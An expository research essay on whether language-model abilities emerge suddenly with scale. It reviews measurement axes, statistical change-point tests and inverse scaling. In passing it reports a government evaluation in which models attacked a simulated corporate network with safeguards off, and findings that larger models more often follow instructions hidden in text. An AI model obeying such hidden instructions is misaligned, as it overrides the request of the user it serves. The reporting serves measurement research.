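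Measuring scale in training tokens doesn't make the definition work, even though PaLM 62B trained on the most text of the three models. PaLM 8B trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so a token count can't separate the two PaLM models. Yet Wei and colleagues report that above-chance performance on the Persian questions needed both PaLM's training data and a model of 62 billion parameters. Parameters and compute both rank PaLM 62B below two models that failed.

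Size is a credible explanation for differences in performance within the PaLM family, because the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models shared their training data, but not for differences between families. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM 62B benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from differences in design, such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested these explanations one at a time, because retraining a model for each difference would cost too much. Some are more plausible for some tasks than for others. Multilingual text could easily help with Persian, but splitting numbers into digits is unlikely to help a model name a film.

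Changing one model is a cleaner test than comparing two families, because differences between developers can't explain any improvement. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which an extra stage of training, which used little compute and a different objective from ordinary next-token prediction, produced emergent performance on several BIG-bench tasks.

### Why pooling families can mislead

A curve that combines several model families mixes the effect of scale with the effects of other differences between the families. These include training data, architecture, any training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, and the tokenizer, which might turn 1,208 into one token or four.

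The test setup can differ too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same model doing better under a different setup. In one of the benchmark's puzzle games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when OpenAI used its own test software, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compacts long histories. If one developer had used the official software and another had used OpenAI's, comparing their models could have made an ability look emergent with no difference in scale.

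An invented example shows how pooling can create a jump on a test with four answer options:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Older family | Newer family |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 26% | not trained |
| 10²² | 28% | not trained |
| 10²³ | 30% | not trained |
| 10²⁴ | not trained | 62% |
| 10²⁵ | not trained | 64% |

Each family gains two points per tenfold increase in compute, but the pooled curve stays close to chance and then rises by 32 points. If the newer family's trend also held for small models, one trained with 10²¹ FLOPs would score 56%, and the ability would have come from the newer training method. No statistical adjustment of the five scores can establish whether it did, because neither family has models on both sides of the gap.

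Pooling model families can also hide jumps. Suppose three families' scores each jump from 0% to 80%, one at 10²² FLOPs, one at 10²³ and one at 10²⁴. Their average score is 0% at 10²¹ FLOPs, then 27%, 53% and 80% at those three scales. This gradual rise would poorly predict the sudden jump that a developer training any one family would see.

This kind of bias is likely in practice because newer model families tend to be trained with both more compute and better methods. A developer's next model may improve for either reason.

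### Loss as a common axis

Pretraining loss is the most promising candidate for a shared axis, and Du and colleagues had already based a definition of emergence on it. Loss reflects how well a developer tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate, and this advantage matters most for small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A small model might therefore fail a task because of bad settings, and a plot against size would make that failure look like an effect of size. The model's higher loss would reveal at least part of the problem.

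Comparing families also requires a common unit of loss, because loss per token depends on the length of the tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 600 nats. If their tokenizers cut the text into 250 and 200 tokens, their losses per token are 2.4 and 3.0. A threshold of 2.2 per token for the first model would correspond to 2.75 for the second. Dividing the total loss by bytes and converting to bits gives both models 0.87 bits per byte.

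Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used this unit to find out what changes the relationship between loss on general text and loss on test questions. They trained a transformer called Llama and a model with a very different design called Mamba, each with roughly 420 million parameters, and varied the training data, tokenizer and other choices. With published models added, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints. The results mostly followed this formula:

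test loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach on the general text and on the test, respectively, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents moved it slightly. The tokenizer and architecture usually made little difference, and model size and optimiser settings made almost none.

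These results are the basis for the equal-loss finding described earlier. But test loss can improve while accuracy stays at chance. Mamba never beat guessing on the science questions of ARC Challenge, yet the formula fitted its test loss there as well as it did elsewhere, so an ability could be absent along the whole curve.

*Small-Scale Experiments* comes closer to testing abilities because it compares loss with accuracy. Its models had 4 million to 268 million parameters and all trained on the same collection of educational web pages. On six multiple-choice tests, models with equal loss had similar accuracy, even when the researchers randomised the models' architecture. This held whether or not accuracy rose steadily as loss fell.

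The finding supports loss as a measure of scale, but mainly for abilities that very small models have. MMLU was one of the six tests, but models this small would be expected to guess on most of it, so their agreement on it is weak evidence about when the ability appears. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, so they did not test how much two otherwise identical runs differ by chance.

### When the training data differ

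Models are harder to compare when their training data differ, as they usually do between developers. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that the result can then depend on which text is used to measure the loss. They reanalysed models from an earlier study, some trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. They measured every model's loss on held-out text from C4 and on a collection of programs in 100 programming languages.

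On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at the same loss on C4 text, but worse at the same loss on code. On HellaSwag, the two groups fell on the same curve when plotted against loss on C4 text, but the C4 models looked much better when plotted against loss on code.

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so a model trained on RedPajama predicts code better than a C4 model of the same size. Matching models by their loss on code therefore pairs a small RedPajama model with a larger C4 model, which has an advantage on a reading test. Plotting scores against a different loss changes the value at which the ability seems to appear, even though each model's answers stay the same.

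Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that their choice of validation text doesn't affect their results. This is compatible with the reversal, because they conclude that training data moves the curve, not that one dataset is better than another.

Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared some training data and ten tests, and measured loss on C4 for both. They show three tests with different trends:

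- CommonsenseQA scores rose smoothly with falling loss in one study but went up and down in the other.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study and none in the other.
- MMLU improved in both, but with different amounts of noise and differently shaped curves.

Some of these differences are weaker evidence than others against using loss as the measure of scale. The studies gave CommonsenseQA different numbers of answer options, so the chance level also differed. Lourie and colleagues explain that the models without a trend on BoolQ covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. These are good reasons to check the details before combining published curves, but they don't prove that equally good models behave differently on the same test.

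Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. The curves were similar to those for compute because perplexity and compute were closely related in Gopher and Chinchilla. They warned that this relationship might not last, because a model that can look up documents, for example, may predict text well with fewer parameters and less compute.

Anyone who claims that, across models from different developers, an ability is absent above a certain loss and present below it would at least have to name the validation text used to measure the loss. The claim would be more convincing if it held for several validation texts.

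### What studies of many families can show

Another approach is to accept that methods differ and ask what the best models have achieved at each level of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of which had further training after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, this score was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of hard maths problems.

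Zhang and colleagues' estimate addresses the practical question of what someone with a given budget can hope for, but it doesn't show what would happen if one developer used ten times the compute and changed nothing else. They don't claim that compute is the only driver, and they note that a model family underrepresented in their data could do better than they estimate.

An upper limit can also count an ability as present at a given level of training compute when almost every model trained with that much compute lacks it. If 97 of 100 such models score at chance and three score 60%, the estimated limit would be about 60%. The three might also be variants of one base model, since many of the 7,000 models share a pretraining run.

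Compute was moderately informative about model scores. When Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to older models and tested them on newer ones, the share of models scoring below the fitted limit missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points. When base models (those without further training) from different families were compared, the model with more compute often scored lower.

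The maths limit rose over time, so later models scored higher with the same amount of compute. A compute threshold for maths would therefore have to include a date. The limit stayed fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks.

The further training mattered most for maths and instruction following, where base models scored far below the limit. On a harder version of MMLU, base models were already close to the limit. Comparing a small base model with a larger, fully trained one could therefore show a jump in maths scores and almost none in general knowledge.

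Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped formula, as did the researchers who pooled 77 models, so their curves can't show whether abilities emerge suddenly. Their formula also can't produce a curve that falls as compute increases.

### A test network in December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest of these, which has stronger security than an earlier network and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with no human help and with their cyber safeguards turned off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated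 fault stopped its twelfth.

This fits the pattern of an ability that is absent and then present, and the repeated attempts make luck an unlikely explanation. Eleven successes out of eleven would be surprising if the true success rate were below about 76%. But all eleven attempts were by one trained model, so they can't show whether another training run would have produced the same ability.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 cybersecurity challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model already had some of the relevant skills, so the difference on this broader test was one of degree. Solving a whole network is a stricter test, because one missing skill can prevent success.

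Neither result shows that scale made the difference. OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed between the releases, and the name "GPT-6" does not specify the model's size. OpenAI says it made GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol partly by changing the pretraining data and how it graded outputs during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. These alignment changes may have had little effect on hacking, but they mean that the models differ in more than scale.

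Whether scale produced the ability may matter little to someone defending a network, since GPT-6 Astra has it either way, but it matters to anyone trying to predict what the next model will be able to do. To attribute the ability to scale, OpenAI would need to train a smaller version of GPT-6 Astra with the same data and methods, give it the same test, and find that it fails.

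## Testing statistically for a discontinuity

Scores can't prove that an ability appears discontinuously, even if a developer trains models of many sizes with the same data and methods, so that only scale can explain the differences between them. At most, the scores can show that the ability appears within a narrow range of sizes, and even that would take more models than most families have.

### Jumps, changes of slope and steep rises

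A jump leaves a gap in the curve. At a change of slope, the curve is unbroken but has a corner, as when a flat line starts to climb. A steep smooth rise has neither a gap nor a corner. These are invented examples, with scores in per cent:

| Curve | 10 billion | 20 billion | 30 billion | 40 billion | 50 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at 32 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
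| Changes of slope at 20 and 50 billion | 5 | 5 | 40 | 66 | 85 | 85 |
| Steep smooth rise | 5 | 7 | 35 | 74 | 83 | 85 |

A developer who trained only the smallest and largest of these models couldn't tell the curves apart. Scores of 5% at 30 billion parameters and 85% at 40 billion would rule out the last two rows, but not an even steeper smooth curve that makes its whole rise between those sizes. Training models closer together doesn't solve this, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite set of points. Joining the dots with straight lines produces one. (Parameter counts are also whole numbers, so in practice a "jump" can only mean a large change over a very small increase in size.)

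Scores can, however, limit how big a jump could be. If true scores never fall as models get larger, a jump between two neighbouring models can't be larger than the difference between those models' true scores. GPT-3's three-digit addition scores allow a jump of up to 72 points between 13 and 175 billion parameters. If an extra model with 50 billion parameters had scored 40%, no jump in that range could have been larger than about 40 points.

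Extra models can also narrow the range of sizes in which the score rises. If the score does jump somewhere in that 13-fold gap, five more models, each sized at the midpoint of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale, would narrow it to an 8% difference in size.

### GPT-3's addition scores and a logistic curve

A statistical test has to compare the scores with a particular smooth curve. A common choice is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0% to 100%. Its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size.

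Two scores determine such a line. GPT-3 scored 8.4% on three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters and 80.4% at 175 billion, so its log-odds were ln(0.084/0.916) = −2.39 and ln(0.804/0.196) = 1.41. The natural logarithm of model size rises by 2.60 between them, so the slope is 3.80/2.60 = 1.46. At 6.7 billion parameters, the logarithm of size is 0.66 lower than at 13 billion, so the line gives log-odds of −3.36, or a score of 3.4%. The actual score was 0.9%.

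| Parameters | Correct out of 2,000, logistic curve | Correct out of 2,000, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 6 | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 18 | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 67 | 18 |
| 13 billion | 168 | 168 |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 1,608 |

The shortfall at 6.7 billion parameters could mean that the rise is sharper than a logistic curve allows, or that the single training run at that size turned out badly. The two explanations fit the results about equally well, because the curve is close to the actual score at 2.7 billion.

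Luck in which questions were on the test can't explain the shortfall, which is about 5.2 standard errors on the log-odds scale when this luck is allowed for in all three scores. Luck in training is harder to assess because there was only one run at each size. If the log-odds of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.38 at every size, the shortfall would be only two standard errors. Repeated runs of the 13-billion-parameter model would then typically score between about 6% and 12%.

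Real variation might be smaller. On HumanEval, Madaan and colleagues' ten repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.17 in log-odds, which would make the gap 3.5 standard errors. But Zhao and colleagues' small addition models varied far more, with some runs failing and others succeeding at the same model size. The gap is therefore informative only if repeated training runs of GPT-3 would have given fairly consistent results on addition.

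Even a reliable gap would be evidence against only this one curve. If the ceiling is 80.5% instead of 100%, the curve is steeper at the bottom and passes through the scores at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters without a jump. It then gives scores that are too low for the smaller models, but adding a floor of about 0.5% would roughly correct this. Hu and colleagues' concavity test, which compares scores with a different smooth curve, has the same limit.

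### Broken neural scaling laws

Each such correction adds a constant to the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a general formula that can bend as many times as necessary:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × …

Here y is a performance measure, such as an error rate, and x is a measure of scale. The constant a is the limit that y approaches as scale grows, b sets the overall height, and c₀ is the first slope on log-log axes. The bracket represents a "break", where the slope changes. It adds three constants: d₁ for the break's position, c₁ for the change in slope and f₁ for how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another such bracket as a factor.

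Even the sharpest possible break is only a change of slope. Suppose a is 0, the error rate starts at 100%, c₀ is 0, c₁ is 1, and the break is at 20 billion parameters. With an f₁ of 1, the error rate is 50% at 20 billion parameters and 33% at 40 billion. With an f₁ of 0.1, the rates are 93% and 50%. As f₁ approaches zero, the curve stays at 100% up to 20 billion and then starts to fall. It still has no gap, so a good fit can't be evidence of a jump.

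The number of constants is a serious problem for most model families. Testing a curve at all requires more model sizes than constants:

| Breaks | Constants | Families in Wei and colleagues' paper with more sizes than constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | LaMDA, GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, Anthropic |
| 1 | 6 | LaMDA, GPT-3 |
| 2 | 9 | LaMDA |
| 3 | 12 | LaMDA |

Caballero and colleagues applied the formula across model sizes by fitting it to published results for the seven smaller GPT-3 models and predicting the score of the largest. They show tasks on which this worked, but say that for many others, seven sizes were far too few because of variation between training runs. A curve with a single break has six parameters, so seven sizes give only one more data point than there are parameters to fit.

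One suggested method for choosing the number of breaks is to set aside the largest few models used for fitting, fit curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the curve that best predicts the models set aside. This would not work for most claims of emergence, because the rise often occurs between the two largest models, and setting aside the largest one would remove the rise from the data.

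Another option is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra constant by the logarithm of the number of observations. *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm* (Diabaté, Nuel and Bouaziz, 2024) uses it to choose the number of breaks in a series. For GPT-3's addition scores, it isn't obvious whether to count models or answers as observations. One more break adds three constants, so with 8 models the penalty is 3 × ln 8, or about 6. With 16,000 answers it is about 29, but the evidence for a break also looks much stronger, because the calculation treats all the answers as independent. Counting models is closer to correct, since the same chance variation in a model's training run affects all 2,000 of its answers.

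Caballero and colleagues define an emergent ability as one whose curve has at least one break. This definition is very broad: they say it covers practically every plot in their paper, and it would include any ability that stays at chance level for a while and then improves slowly.

They also tested how much data it takes to find a sharp break. They trained a one-layer transformer on four-digit addition with between 144 and 1,008 training examples, using more than 1,000 seeds for each amount. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if their results extended to at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, the results had to extend to about 415. So when a break is sharp enough, the results from before it contain almost no information about it, however many runs there are.

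### Methods that locate a break

In statistics, a change-point is a place in an ordered series where the series' behaviour changes. Several studies of language models use methods that find the most likely position of a change-point, and some of these methods return a position even when there is none.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* looks for the point of greatest acceleration. For a score f at training step t and a chosen distance Δ, it picks the t that maximises

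[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Some point always has the highest value, so the formula always gives a break, even when there is none. The choice of axis can also change the result. For GPT-3's addition scores, with straight lines drawn between the models' scores, the formula gives a break at 13 billion parameters if Δ is a doubling in size, but at 6.7 billion if Δ is 5 billion parameters.

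The paper applied the formula to checkpoints from three BERT training runs. It found one break when some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, and another slightly later when the models began to do well on a grammar test. The breaks came in the same order across seeds, which is better evidence of a real change than the formula, though it concerns changes during training and not between model sizes.

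CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, compares the average score before each position with the average after it. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) uses a version that places the change-point where these averages differ most. When scores rise steadily, the difference is the same wherever the series is divided, so noise alone determines the change-point. For example, scores of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give a difference of 30 at every division.

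Manna and colleagues compared CUSUM with the software library ruptures, which divides a series into segments that are as uniform as possible and applies a penalty for each extra segment. Unlike CUSUM, ruptures can report no change if the penalty is high enough. The researchers trained an OPT model on 100 million words and measured how strongly it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones at checkpoints up to step 30,800. For the nine kinds of sentence where the correct preference appeared late, CUSUM placed the average change-point at step 20,367 and ruptures placed it at step 6,994. When two reasonable methods disagree this much, neither estimate should be taken as the moment the ability appeared.

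Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained transformers on an artificial language and tested whether the models could unscramble its sentences. To find when this ability appeared, they plotted accuracy against the logarithm of training steps and fitted a bilinear spline, which assumes that the curve consists of two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. Because the lines have to meet, the method can find a change of slope but not a jump.

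Their best evidence is that the breakpoint moved later when they increased the number of properties that words in the language could describe, roughly in proportion to that number to the power of 1.4. Random noise would be unlikely to produce such a regular shift. Their theory doesn't explain this exponent, although it correctly predicted the square-root relationship they found for a different measure.

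(Lubana and colleagues don't rely on breakpoints alone to define emergence. They also require several tasks to improve at once, and the model to learn a structure in the data that those tasks share.)

To test whether a series has a change-point, Diabaté and colleagues compare the fit with one break to the fit with none. They try every possible position for the break and keep the largest improvement in fit. Trying many positions makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large improvement, so the cutoff has to be higher than for a break at a position chosen in advance. Their approximations assume many observations, and they switch to different formulas when there are fewer than about 100 on one side of the break. In their simulations of how well the method locates breaks, each series had 500 or 1,000 observations, far more than the number of models in any model family.

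### Telling a jump from a change of slope

Unlike these methods, the one Fearnhead and Liu (2009) designed in *Efficient Bayesian Analysis of Multiple Changepoint Models with Dependence across Segments* separates a jump from a corner in a continuous curve. It models a series as a chain of quadratic curves with normally distributed noise. At each change-point, the next curve either continues from where the last one ended or starts at a new height. The method treats both as equally likely in advance and calculates how probable each is given the data.

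A test that cannot represent smooth changes will tend to count them as jumps. In measurements of rock from a borehole, a version of the method that allowed only jumps found nearly twice as many as the full method, which allows both kinds of change. Three of the jump-only version's clear detections looked spurious.

Fearnhead and Liu also measured how large a jump has to be for the method to find it. They added jumps of different sizes to a smooth curve and checked whether the method gave a probability above one half to a jump close to the right place. With 200 or more observations, the jump generally had to be more than three times the standard deviation of the noise, and with 800, more than twice that standard deviation. If scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, a developer with 200 model sizes could expect to find only jumps of more than about 15 points.

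The method did worst when the jump was at the steepest part of the curve. This is a problem for research on emergence, because that is where people suspect a jump. The tests used simulated data and the borehole series, so the method's accuracy on benchmark scores is unknown. Benchmark scores would also violate some of its assumptions, since their noise is larger in the middle of the range than near 0% or 100%.

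### The dip test

Hartigan's dip test instead checks whether a set of results forms more than one cluster. It finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the results and measures the largest difference between that distribution and the results. A large difference is evidence of at least two clusters.

Zhao and colleagues used it to confirm the clusters among their partly reset language models (p < 0.001 for the losses on the correct answers) and among their grammar models.

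Two clusters of scores among repeated runs at one size don't imply a jump between sizes. If the share of successful runs rises smoothly from 5% to 95% as models grow, the scores can form two clear clusters at every size in between. Conversely, if every run below 10 billion parameters scored about 10% and every run above it scored about 80%, the average would jump sharply, but the dip test would show only one cluster at each size.

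Pooling scores across model sizes wouldn't help detect a discontinuity, because a steep but smooth curve also gives a cluster of low scores and a cluster of high ones if few of the models fall in the middle.

### Searching many curves for jumps

Even an accurate test gives false results if someone runs it often enough. Schaeffer and colleagues' figures for BIG-bench imply 88,000 combinations of task, metric and model family. This is probably too high, because most tasks are unlikely to use all 39 of BIG-bench's preferred metrics.

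If a test wrongly reports a jump in 1% of smooth curves, a search through 88,000 of them would produce about 880 false jumps. With only one metric per task, there would still be 2,200 curves and about 22 false jumps. The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of curves. To keep the chance of any false jump below 5%, a result would have to be about 5 standard errors from the smooth curve to count as a jump in a search of 88,000, or 4.2 in a search of 2,200.

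GPT-3's shortfall at 6.7 billion parameters would pass both cutoffs if the only source of error were chance in which questions were asked, and neither if training runs varied as much as Madaan and colleagues' did. These cutoffs would be too strict for someone who had chosen three-digit addition in advance, but the task is well known largely because of the shape of its curve.

Counting the curves doesn't fully solve the problem, because all of a model's scores come from the same training run and so aren't independent. If the largest model in a family came from an unusually good run, scores on many tasks could appear to jump at that size. Testing on new questions would reveal jumps caused by luck in the questions, but only a second training run could show that the first was unusual.

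### A minimal test

A reasonable test could start with a rough series of models to find where the score rises. The developer would then write down a plan before training any more of them, for example:

- **Hypothesis to test:** the average score follows a logistic curve and needs at least a fourfold increase in size to rise from 10% to 90%.
- **Alternative:** the rise is faster than that.
- **Sizes:** eight, each 20% larger than the last, which covers a 3.6-fold range around the rise.
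- **Seeds:** ten new training runs at each size.
- **Questions:** 1,000 that were not part of the rough series, the same for every model.

Under the hypothesis, the average score can rise by at most 14 points between neighbouring sizes. If runs of the same size have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 4.5 points. There are seven pairs of neighbours, so a cutoff of 2.7 standard errors is safer than the usual 2. The developer would therefore reject the hypothesis if the average rose by more than about 26 points between any two neighbouring sizes.

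The number of seeds needed depends heavily on how much scores vary between runs. If half the runs score near zero and the other half near 80%, the standard deviation is about 40 points, and the same precision would take 160 runs at each size. A few repeated runs at one size in the middle of the rise would show whether scores split this way.

Even the cheaper version needs 80 training runs. This is realistic for small models, since researchers have already trained 50 Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, but not for models that cost millions of dollars each.

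If the test rejected the hypothesis, the developer could say that the rise in average score takes less than a fourfold increase in size. Repeating the test with sizes 5% apart might show that the rise is narrower still. If the test did not reject the hypothesis, the curve could still contain a small jump, because a 10-point jump on an otherwise gradual curve would usually stay below the cutoff.

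## Abilities that get worse with scale, or worse and then better

On some tasks, larger models score worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. If scores fall and then recover in still larger models, the scaling is U-shaped. The criteria of sharpness, discontinuity and unpredictability could apply to a fall as easily as to a rise. Only the presence criterion requires a rise, so whether an ability that disappears with scale can count as emergent depends on the definition.

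### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known examples of inverse scaling come from a public contest. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it drew 99 submissions and produced 11 winning datasets. They ran the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that entrants couldn't try beforehand, to catch tasks that only exploited the quirks of one model family. Entrants could also fake inverse scaling by labeling wrong answers as right, so the team had people answer a sample of each dataset. Their answers matched the labels at least 98% of the time.

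All 11 winners got third prizes. The organisers gave no higher prize, partly because many tasks didn't sufficiently demonstrate that failure would matter in the real world. They propose four causes:

- Strong prior (four tasks): the model follows familiar text instead of the prompt. Memo Trap asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and larger models more often prefer "fonder".
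- Unwanted imitation (one task): the model copies human mistakes. In Modus Tollens, it reads that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John has no dog. Larger models tend to reject the valid conclusion that John has no pet.
- Distractor task (four tasks): the model does an easier task that resembles the real one.
- Misleading examples (two tasks): the solved examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was worth taking. In the examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, but in the test question the outcome goes the other way.

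NeQA, one of the distractor tasks, has 300 questions. Its creators inserted "not" after "is" in an existing multiple-choice dataset, which swaps the right and wrong answers. In one question, the model must choose whether a beagle is not a type of "dog" or "pigeon". It is correct if it gives "pigeon" the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Small models score about that, apparently because they can't handle the format. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOPs of training compute, Gopher, GPT-3 and the Anthropic models fall below 50% because they increasingly choose answers like "dog", which would be correct without the "not".

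A model can therefore score well below chance even when it has learned the relevant facts. It could not choose the wrong answer this reliably without having learned that a beagle is a dog.

### Six of the eleven turn upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same tasks to PaLM, whose largest version took about 4.5 times the training compute of any model in the contest. These are the scores on the ten tasks that use accuracy, in per cent:

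| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs (rounding) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
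| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |

The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, uses loss, where lower is better, and its losses were 0.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7. Wei, Kim and colleagues label this inverse too, so by their count six tasks got worse and then better, one improved throughout and four kept getting worse. The labels involve some judgement. At the largest size, Prompt Injection recovered about a quarter of the performance it had lost, and Memo Trap, which they call U-shaped, recovered about two fifths.

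McKenzie and colleagues reply that the larger PaLM models still do worse than small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The largest model also does worse than the smallest on Modus Tollens, scoring 76% against 100%. It beats the smallest only on Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. The difference between the two on NeQA is 3.7 points, which could be luck on a test of 300 questions. Wei, Kim and colleagues concede much of this, and say that a U-shape doesn't mean the task is solved.

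The left side of some of these curves is also weak evidence that performance falls with scale. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the first step on the curve combines a 150-fold increase in compute with a change in the ratio of data to parameters. On Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, the 8-billion-parameter model scored lowest, so PaLM's decline depends entirely on that first step. Other model families also declined on these tasks, which makes PaLM's decline more believable.

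Performance doesn't always recover fully in still larger models. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did very well on Modus Tollens and Into the Unknown, but worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. In several model families, performance on Prompt Injection instead followed an inverted U, improving with scale and then getting worse. Models apparently became able to copy or capitalise a sentence as asked, and then began to follow instructions hidden inside it.

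The prompt can change the shape of declining curves, as it can with rising ones. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one randomly chosen solved example to the prompt, the four declining tasks became U-shaped or flat. With a fixed example they wrote themselves, scores on Pattern Match Suppression still declined. When a handwritten example included its reasoning, NeQA scores were 53.7%, 52.7%, 69.3% and 89.0%, which they count as positive scaling.

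### The distractor account

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each of the eleven tasks contains a true task and a distractor task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, which gives them the wrong answer. Large models can ignore the distractor and do the true task. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

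In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) split the NeQA task into two skills, answering the original question and understanding the negation. They found that the first improved linearly with scale, while the second followed an S-shaped curve with an abrupt transition.

A simple model shows how two improving skills can produce a U. Suppose a model would answer the original two-option question correctly with probability a, and takes the "not" into account with probability n, independently. It gets the negated question right if it does both or neither:

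accuracy = a × n + (1 − a) × (1 − n)

| a (knows the answer) | n (notices the "not") | Accuracy on the negated question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |

Neither skill ever declines, but extra knowledge lowers the score while n is below one half and raises it once n is above one half. This also fits another finding by Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, that NeQA moves from inverse to U-shaped to positive scaling with stronger prompts or model families, since both should raise n.

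The account is less helpful for predicting whether or where a curve will turn. McKenzie and colleagues think it plausible that larger models will overcome distractors and misleading examples, but find the effects of strong priors and unwanted imitation harder to predict. They expected models to keep getting more vulnerable to injected instructions as they grew. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) has since reported a similar trend in the Qwen3 family. When the prompt contained distracting instructions and the models answered without written reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. All three mixture-of-experts models tested did better when allowed to reason.

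*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that resistance to distracting context generally increased with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. But according to *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), larger Cerebras-GPT models were better at resisting context that was meaningful but false, and more prone to copy irrelevant or random tokens. "Resisting distraction" is therefore probably too broad to have one scaling trend, since the trend may depend on the kind of distraction.

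### Applying the criteria to a U

Hindsight Neglect can pass the presence test, since two PaLM models score a little under 50%, one scores far below that, and the largest scores 88.3%. Redefine fails because the smallest model scores above chance and the largest doesn't. Resisting Correction also fails, because every model scores above chance and so the ability is never absent.

Whether an ability counts as emergent can depend heavily on the smallest model tested, as in the Modus Tollens task. The published PaLM family started at 8 billion parameters, and its three scores of 0%, 57.7% and 76.0% look like an ability that is absent and then present. The scores no longer fit that pattern when the 1-billion-parameter model, which scored 100%, is included. But its score is poor evidence of logical reasoning, because the correct answer to every question in the dataset is "Yes", so a model that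 always prefers "Yes" would also get 100%.

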